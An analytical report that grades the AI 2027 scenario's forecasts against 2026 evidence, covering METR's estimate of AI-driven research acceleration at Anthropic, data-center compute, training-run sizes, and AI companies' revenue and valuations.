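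In its November figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. A company with agents this uneven still needs its engineers for the hard parts, which then determine how fast the whole project moves.

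### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much faster the models were improving rather than how much faster people worked.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its benchmark scores for unreleased models and its forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models to analyze the data.

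METR's public case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

After considering all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved shared the central judgment.

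*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part than AI in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

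### From "twice as fast" to "five months ahead"

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. This number is easy to reproduce. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Adding 80% of the extra progress gives 1.8. Starting from the measured 1.9x instead of a doubling gives about 1.7 with either method.

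Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is much more impressive than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work about five times as fast to achieve that.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached an even higher rough estimate of 10. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If AI doubles overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers' speed has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised the estimate to 10 because the remaining ideas are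 harder to find after several months of fast progress.

Anthropic's staff informally reported that the company's internal models made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra thought this matched her estimate surprisingly well. But the match is weak support, because the staff's estimates had probably been too high in spring and Cotra's could easily be off by a factor of two.

Lifland and colleagues called the 1.7 "5 months ahead" of AI 2027. METR published in early November 2026, so they are claiming that the scenario doesn't reach this much acceleration until April 2027.

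A simple conversion gives Anthropic a shorter lead of about two months, because the multiplier of 2.4 is between the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 and its 3 for January 2027. A five-month lead would require a multiplier above 4, the scenario's value for March.

Part of the difference may come from the measures' different baselines. METR compared the current rate of progress with the past rate, while AI 2027's multiplier compares progress with AI to what the same company would achieve today without it. If the easy ideas are gone, progress without AI would now be slower than it used to be, and the multiplier would be higher than 2.4. It is unclear whether this could raise the multiplier above 4, so the evidence that Anthropic was ahead is stronger than the evidence that it was five months ahead.

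The result also surprised the forecasters. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. They took METR's report as strong evidence that the model was wrong and moved their forecasts for 2027 much earlier.

### How much the lead depends on one estimate

The next table applies the simple conversion to other values that METR considered possible, keeping AI's share at 80%.

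| Progress relative to the past rate | Speed-up due to AI | Multiplier | When AI 2027 reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgment) | 1.2 | 1.4 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 | Mid-2026 |
| 2 (central estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | January 2027 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgment) | 2.4 | 3.8 | About March 2027 |

METR's range therefore runs from a delay of more than half a year to a lead of about four months. The central estimate is the best single guess, but the scenario could still have been ahead of reality in November. If AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration, the multiplier would be lower in every row.

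### Can anyone check the evidence?

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

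Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the redacted evidence must make a stronger case than the published evidence. That is plausible, since METR called the redacted material the most informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The redacted evidence may therefore support METR's conclusion without settling it.

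The reasons for the 80% are also redacted, so AI's share is the hardest part of the estimate to check, and it is the part that AI 2027's prediction is about.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Including the internal models rules out that interpretation, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to those models, so it relied partly on Anthropic's scores.

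### One company and its benchmarks

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analyzed the index. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores would give a truer picture.

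AI 2027's multiplier describes only the leading company, so looking at a single company is reasonable, but applying the result to the whole industry would be a mistake. The OpenAI and Google data in Naam's critique suggest that those companies' agents still struggle with real work. Without comparable data from Anthropic, it is unclear whether that company is far ahead of them.

METR's conclusion also applies only to well-specified tasks. The comparison with the past is fair in one respect, because the index used such tasks in both periods. But if companies put more effort into training on problems whose answers a computer can check, scores would rise faster than usefulness in messier work. Research includes a lot of that work, such as deciding which question to ask.

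Progress has sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. Reasoning models used more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from the success or failure of their attempts. Their arrival probably doesn't directly explain METR's result, because they had already appeared during its baseline period. But it shows that a new training method can speed up progress for a while, and a similar change could have contributed in late 2025.

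Before METR's report, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz argued that people who took the companies' statements seriously should not have been surprised by the report. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) still worried that some people were overreacting to it.

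The range of earlier estimates is a reason to move only part of the way toward METR's figure, which is new and very uncertain but comes from people with far better access than anyone else outside the company. A multiplier of about 2 at Anthropic in late 2026 would fit both kinds of evidence and put the scenario almost exactly on schedule.

### Anthropic's threshold for rapid progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI and not from, say, more computing power.

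In its public risk report from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

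METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had probably also crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore evidence of Anthropic's expectations for 2027, but does not confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of progress in 2026.

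## Data centers and training runs

AI 2027's forecasts of computing power held up well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost exactly the power capacity predicted for OpenBrain, though only about 70% of the chips, and the world had slightly more AI chips than predicted. The forecasts of training runs did worse, since probably nobody had trained a model as large as Agent-0 by the end of 2025. There are no reliable figures for the leading models of 2026.

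| Quantity | AI 2027 | Best estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's computing capacity, end of 2025 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million (OpenAI) | About three months late |
| Leader's power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) | On schedule |
| Value of the leader's data centers, end of 2025 | $100 billion | $50–70 billion (OpenAI) | Behind |
| Leader's power, end of 2026 | 6 GW | 5–6 GW (forecast) | Roughly on schedule |
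| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, about 16 million running | On schedule |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 50 million or more (trend) | Ahead |
| Data center spending, 2025 | $400 billion | $450–600 billion | Ahead |
| Data center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | $770 billion to $1 trillion | Ahead |
| Largest public model's training run, late 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 5×10²⁶ | Probably missed |
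| Agent-1's training run, February 2026 | 4×10²⁷ FLOP | Unknown | Probably missed |

### OpenAI's chips and power

OpenAI reported that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this capacity into a number of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at about that time. It then divides the power by what each kind of chip needs, including the rest of the server. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion is similar, at 1.64 million.

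The estimate could be too high. If the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling, which Epoch AI considers unlikely, OpenAI would have had little more than 1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate could also be too low, because it probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including those chips would add at most about 25%, and the total would still be below 2.5 million.

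OpenAI had as much power as AI 2027 predicted for OpenBrain but less computing capacity, because its chips were less efficient. OpenBrain needs 800 watts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI needed about 1,100. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips need roughly 830 watts for the same capacity, so OpenBrain's figure is plausible only if nearly all its chips are new. OpenAI still had about three older chips for every two new ones.

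Dean's supplement was more accurate than the scenario's footnote. It gives the leading company 9% of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents while Agent-1 is in training, or an average of 1.6 million between July 2025 and February 2026. If OpenAI's capacity kept growing about fourfold a year, it reached the footnote's figure of 2.5 million around the end of March 2026. That took twelve months instead of the predicted nine, which is 0.75 times the predicted pace.

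The $100 billion is harder to check because OpenAI rents its computing power. At the scenario's implied price of $40,000 per H100-equivalent, the equipment OpenAI used was worth $70 billion. At Dean's lower prices for 2025, it was worth about $50 billion. Annual costs are easier to compare. Dean predicted that the leading AI company would pay $16 billion for computing in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI paid almost exactly the predicted amount in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

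No other AI developer clearly reached OpenBrain's level either:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

Google as a whole owned about 5 million, twice as many as OpenBrain. But it rented many of them to cloud customers and used others for products such as advertising, and Epoch AI's figure for DeepMind, about half of Google's total, is a guess. The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

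Anthropic has since caught up quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, the amount AI 2027 predicted for OpenBrain in 2026. In spring, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, compared with the 6 predicted for OpenBrain.

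### Single sites and linked campuses

The largest single data center in December 2025 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 626 megawatts. By June 2026 it was xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts according to Epoch AI. The first site on Epoch's list due to pass 2 gigawatts is a Microsoft one planned for May 2028. If OpenBrain's 2 gigawatts are taken to mean a single site, the scenario would be more than two years ahead of reality.

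In AI 2027, OpenBrain's data centers are spread across the United States. According to the AI Futures Project's footnote, fiber cables worth billions of dollars connect them so well that they work almost as if they were next door to each other. OpenAI's capacity was at least as scattered. Its largest site in Epoch AI's listing for the end of 2025 had 321 megawatts, a sixth of OpenAI's total, and OpenAI shared that site with Microsoft.

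OpenAI matched the size of OpenBrain's network, but there is no public evidence that it could use its sites as one computer. This matters for AI 2027's prediction that the new data centers could train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 150 days. At 30% of their theoretical speed, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 7×10²⁷ FLOP in that time if they had been used for nothing else. New Carlisle alone could have performed about 2×10²⁷ FLOP.

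### The world's chips and spending

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the method, which combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' figures and news reports for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sales are the right comparison for Dean's 18 million because his figure counts all chips produced. Fewer chips were running, since buyers need time to install them. The number was about 16 million if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

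Dean expected total AI computing capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year. He thought shortages of high-speed memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, would limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year, and that better chips would contribute a further factor of 1.35. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

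The prediction for the end of 2026 therefore looks too low, because it requires the total only to double in a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers bought about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so at that growth rate they would buy almost 30 million in 2026. The total would reach 40 million around the end of September and nearly 50 million by the end of the year. Emberson's longer trend would give about 65 million.

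Spending was also higher than predicted. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that the largest technology companies' capital spending had been growing by about 70% a year. At that growth rate, if spending reaches an annual rate of $1 trillion only in December 2026, the totals would be roughly $450 billion for 2025 and $770 billion for 2026. If $1 trillion is instead the total for 2026, the 2025 total would be about $600 billion.

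This growth is becoming harder to finance. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. From then on, they would have to draw on savings or outside money to keep building at that rate. The scenario depends on this growth continuing for only one more year, since Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about double the likely total for 2026.

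### How outsiders estimate the size of a training run

One method uses the model and its training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.8×10²⁵ operations (FLOP), almost twice as many as GPT-4's.

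The other method uses the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second × seconds × utilization

Dean estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for about four months to train its next large model, which it later released as GPT-4.5. Four months is about 10⁷ seconds, and an H100's theoretical speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips achieved 30% of that speed in practice (30% utilization), the run took 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ × 0.3 = 3×10²⁶ FLOP.

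Leading American companies now rarely publish these numbers, and Epoch AI has little data on their models after early 2025. Reinforcement learning makes estimates even harder, because chips run less efficiently during it. Dean assumes 20% utilization for reinforcement learning, compared with 35% for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. Outsiders also have to decide whether the computing used for the model's practice attempts counts as training.

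### Did anyone train a model as large as Agent-0?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but it stressed that its uncertainty was "extremely wide" because companies reveal so little. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. These judgments are compatible because the difference between GPT-4.5's estimated 3×10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ is well within the error of such estimates. Both runs are much smaller than Agent-0's 10²⁷ FLOP.

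AI 2027 set its target by extending the existing trend. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP in about August 2025. The largest known run fell short of that by a factor of two.

The prediction for Agent-1 was bolder. In Dean's schedule, OpenBrain finishes training it in February 2026, using 4×10²⁷ FLOP. At 30% utilization, the run would have taken almost eleven months at the largest site in the world at the end of 2025. A company could have finished by February only by linking several large sites, and no company is known to have done so on this scale.

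It is unclear whether any training run passed Agent-0's size in the rest of 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in the middle of the year, but developers that don't publish their training compute may have done larger ones. New Carlisle reached 910 megawatts in March, enough for a 10²⁷ run in about eight weeks. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI released later in the year may well have passed Agent-0's size. The AI Futures Project dropped the compute predictions for late 2025 from its August regrading, so the regrading doesn't settle the question.

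### Where the computing power went

OpenAI had enough chips for a much larger training run. If its capacity grew steadily during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 8.5×10²⁷ operations in a year at 30% utilization. About half of OpenAI's spending on computing went to research and development, and a run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 12% of that half.

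Dean expected the leading company to divide its computing power differently in 2025, with 40% going to training runs, 20% to generating training data, 5% to experiments and 30% to serving users. In his figures for Agent-0 and Agent-1, he also assumed that the whole 40% would go to one model at a time. Real companies train several models a year, along with many smaller ones that they never release.

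Serving users took a larger share of computing than Dean expected, apparently close to half at OpenAI. Demand has been a strong reason to keep that share high. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to use all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

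A company with many users also has a reason to avoid very large models, because they take more computing every time someone uses them. Dean assumes that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. Going from 3×10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP would therefore make a model about six times as large, and each word it generated would take about six times as much computing.

Reinforcement learning let developers improve models without making them larger. It also suits scattered data centers better than pre-training does, because copies of a model can work on practice problems at different sites and send back only the results. The AI Futures Project thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably started from the same pre-trained model, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 came from later stages of training.

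Dean foresaw this shift. He expected pre-training to fall from 60% of the computing used for training runs in 2024 to 40% in 2026 and 10% in early 2027. But he wrongly expected the total computing used to train a single model to keep growing as fast as before.

If OpenAI's largest training run used about an eighth of its research computing, most of it was left for trying out ideas, training smaller models and generating data. Experiments probably used much of that remainder, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

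### What the different mix means for 2027

AI 2027 correctly predicted how much computing power companies would have, but apparently not how they would use it. The size of the largest training run was a poor guide to progress, since coding ability stayed fairly close to the predicted schedule through 2025 without a run of Agent-0's size.

The lack of much larger training runs so far could make AI progress in 2027 faster or slower than in the scenario. Companies now have the chips for such runs, so they may still get the gains that AI 2027 expected from them in 2025 and 2026. But they may have held back because early attempts showed that larger runs were not worth the cost. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing what the companies have tried.

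In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain raises the share of its computing power used for experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. Even without new chips, this would give its researchers almost six times as much computing power for experiments and, by Greenblatt's formula, slightly more than double the speed of research. Moving to 35% would speed up research by only about 16% at a company that already uses 25% of its computing power for experiments. If real companies are in that position, they already have most of a speed-up that comes only during the takeoff in AI 2027.

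## Revenue and company valuations

AI 2027 predicted the leading AI company's revenue and valuation. Its revenue forecasts were slightly too low. The leading company's revenue was about 10% above the prediction at the end of 2025 and passed the 2026 prediction roughly six months early. Valuations were far below the predictions in 2025 but much closer to them by December 2026.

### Revenue passed the 2026 target early

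AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI passed $20 billion in 2025, more than three times its figure of about $6 billion for 2024, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (Fortune, 2026). This growth also fits AI 2027's prediction that AI companies' revenue would triple in a year.

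In its February grading, the AI Futures Project gave revenue and valuation a combined pace of 80%. Lifland explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that this was an average and that valuation had scored 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The table shows these figures on an annual basis, along with February figures that a reader collected in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

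| Period | OpenAI, annualized | Anthropic, annualized |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | – |
| February 2026 | Over $25 billion | $14 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | $46 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | – |

The quarterly rows are three months' revenue multiplied by four, so they approximate annualized revenue in the middle of the quarter and are too low for its last month if revenue is growing. If Anthropic's revenue grew steadily between the two quarters, it passed an annualized $55 billion around the end of June 2026. That was 15 months after AI 2027 came out, rather than the 21 months it predicted, or 1.4 times the predicted pace.

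Dean's forecast of $45 billion in revenue for the leading company in calendar year 2026 also looks too low. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, the company will take in $45.5 billion in the last three quarters alone.

Growth has slowed, however. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November. OpenAI's annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and EconoTimes reported that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

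### The verdict on valuations depends on the date

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at one third of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project got 44% because it graded valuation differently. AI 2027 predicted an increase from $300 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2025. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, an increase to $500 billion is 42% of the way, which is close to the project's 44%.

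Valuations then rose quickly. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that it raised $11 billion in November at $1.25 trillion, after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $380 billion in February, sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported that this was above the initial price range of $70 to $78. On 1 December the shares traded above $110, which implies a value of about $2 trillion.

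The next table compares these valuations with the scenario's valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, $1 trillion at the end of 2025 and $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. The comparison assumes steady percentage growth between those dates.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Months after publication | Months in the scenario | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500 billion | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
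| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | 12 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Early November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 19 | 12 | 0.6 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 19.5 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 1 December 2026 | Anthropic | About $2 trillion | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |

Most of the delay arose in the first six months. The scenario's highest valuation rose by two thirds in its first two months, and the actual one reached that level four months late. Because the period was so short, this delay reduced the pace to one third of the scenario's. That ratio was a poor guide to the following year, when the highest valuation took about 13 months to triple from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion, compared with about 12 in the scenario.

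The last row is sensitive to the date chosen because it uses the share price on a single day. Anthropic's shares had traded at about $82 a week earlier, which would give a pace of roughly 0.7. They rose by a third around the time they joined an index of very large companies, and funds that track such an index have to buy its shares regardless of price.

Anthropic's valuation also depends on which shares are counted. A week before the sale, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave a target of up to $1.02 trillion. But with the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure, Anthropic would be worth $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, the top of the initial price range. The lower target probably leaves out shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. With the smaller share count, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on 1 December, and the pace falls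 from 0.9 to 0.7.

AI 2027's dates are also somewhat unclear. In spring 2026 Lifland said the scenario showed $1 trillion in April 2026 and $3 trillion in December, and judged valuations to be "about on trend". He relied partly on private trading in the two companies' shares, which at times implied valuations above $1 trillion. Using his dates raises the pace for OpenAI's official March valuation from 0.6 to 0.8 but barely changes the last two rows.

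Anthropic's shares would have to rise to about $138 for the company to be worth $2.5 trillion by the end of the year. That is possible after such a volatile start, but the company will more likely reach that valuation later.

### Why valuations fell behind revenue

Investors paid much less for each dollar of revenue than AI 2027 assumed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario, estimated in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $7 billion in early 2025. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation was therefore about 43 times its revenue. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026 and has revenue of $55 billion, a ratio of 45, so the forecast in effect assumes that the ratio would stay about the same.

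OpenAI's actual valuation was 25 times its revenue at the end of 2025. When Anthropic sold shares, its valuation was 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At 45 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $3 trillion.

The lower ratio suggests that investors expect profits to grow more slowly than they would if AI were about to take over most intellectual work. They may also be worried about costs and competition. The Straits Times listed high spending, debt and regulation among investors' concerns. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors reduced their planned investments in OpenAI and that the company lowered its target from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion. Market prices support the scenario's predictions for 2027 less than the revenue figures do, although markets can be wrong about AI.

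### OpenAI or Anthropic?

Dean based his revenue forecast on OpenAI's past results and assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would still be the leading company in 2027. Anthropic now has more revenue and a higher valuation. Since OpenBrain stands for whichever company is leading, it is fair to grade the 2026 predictions against Anthropic. But choosing the most successful company afterward gives the forecast several chances to come true, so it helps to also grade the predictions against OpenAI alone.

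The switch makes little difference to the revenue comparison. Steady growth from $18 billion to $55 billion would have taken the leading company to about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, which is what OpenAI had. The $50 billion also matches the figure in Dean's supplement for the end of the year. OpenAI would need to grow by 10% in December to reach $55 billion, which looks unlikely after two flat months.

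The choice makes more difference to valuation. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is half of what AI 2027 predicted for the leader.

### How FutureSearch got to $100 billion

FutureSearch asked how a leading company could earn enough to pay for the research in AI 2027, not what OpenAI's revenue would most likely be. It looked for a plausible route to $100 billion of annualized revenue by mid-2027, and found that the record time to reach that level had been falling by 40% per decade. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest rise ever, but consistent with that trend.

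| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8 times |
| Software that assists workers | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6 times |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125 times |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3 times |

Two thirds of the revenue had to come from agents that do whole jobs or large parts of them, a business that hardly existed in early 2025. The five kinds FutureSearch considered were assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers, software engineers and researchers.

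The total looks well within reach, because Anthropic needs to grow only about 12% a quarter from its third-quarter level to pass $100 billion by mid-2027. The breakdown is harder to check, because neither company's published totals separate agents from other products. Claude Code's rapid growth shows that at least software engineering became a large market. FutureSearch also rejected API sales, where customers connect their own software to a model and pay by usage, as a major source of growth. That judgment looks doubtful for Anthropic, which had 55% of businesses' spending on such access. But many of those customers use the models to run agents, so the same sale could belong in either category.

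### Is revenue a good measure of capability?

The AI Futures Project calls revenue and valuations "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing". Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks because customers have reason to stop paying for a model that scores well but doesn't help them.

In August 2026 the project went further and used revenue as one of three ways to predict the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI for coding. The AI Futures Project fitted a curve to the leading company's revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index:

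R = R₀ × 10^(ΔE/15)

R₀ is current revenue, and ΔE is the number of points the index gains. Revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, and the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone, and find the date when the curve reaches that amount. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a guess that is ten times too low makes the predicted date a year too early. If revenue grows fivefold a year, the same mistake makes the date about 17 months too early.

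They expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their central estimate. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter. At that rate it would grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly below that range. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but this method would now give a somewhat later date. The project gives more weight to coding uplift because it has a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of how much money one would make.

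Readers of the AI Futures Project blog objected that revenue could overstate or understate progress in AI capabilities. A company can sell more of what its models already do without getting closer to replacing programmers, and competition can force prices down while models improve.

One reader suspected that much of the revenue in 2026 came from companies' trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Trial projects don't explain Anthropic's figures well. The company reported net revenue retention of 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Firms that were only experimenting would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, although a few very large customers could account for much of the increase.

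Circular financing is a more serious problem for valuations than for revenue. When Anthropic went public, seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of its shares. Several of them sell Anthropic chips or cloud computing, so some of the money will return to them as revenue. The purchases support demand for Anthropic's shares, but the money raised is not part of Anthropic's own $17 billion in revenue. The deals would inflate that figure only if the investors, or companies they finance, also bought Claude in return.

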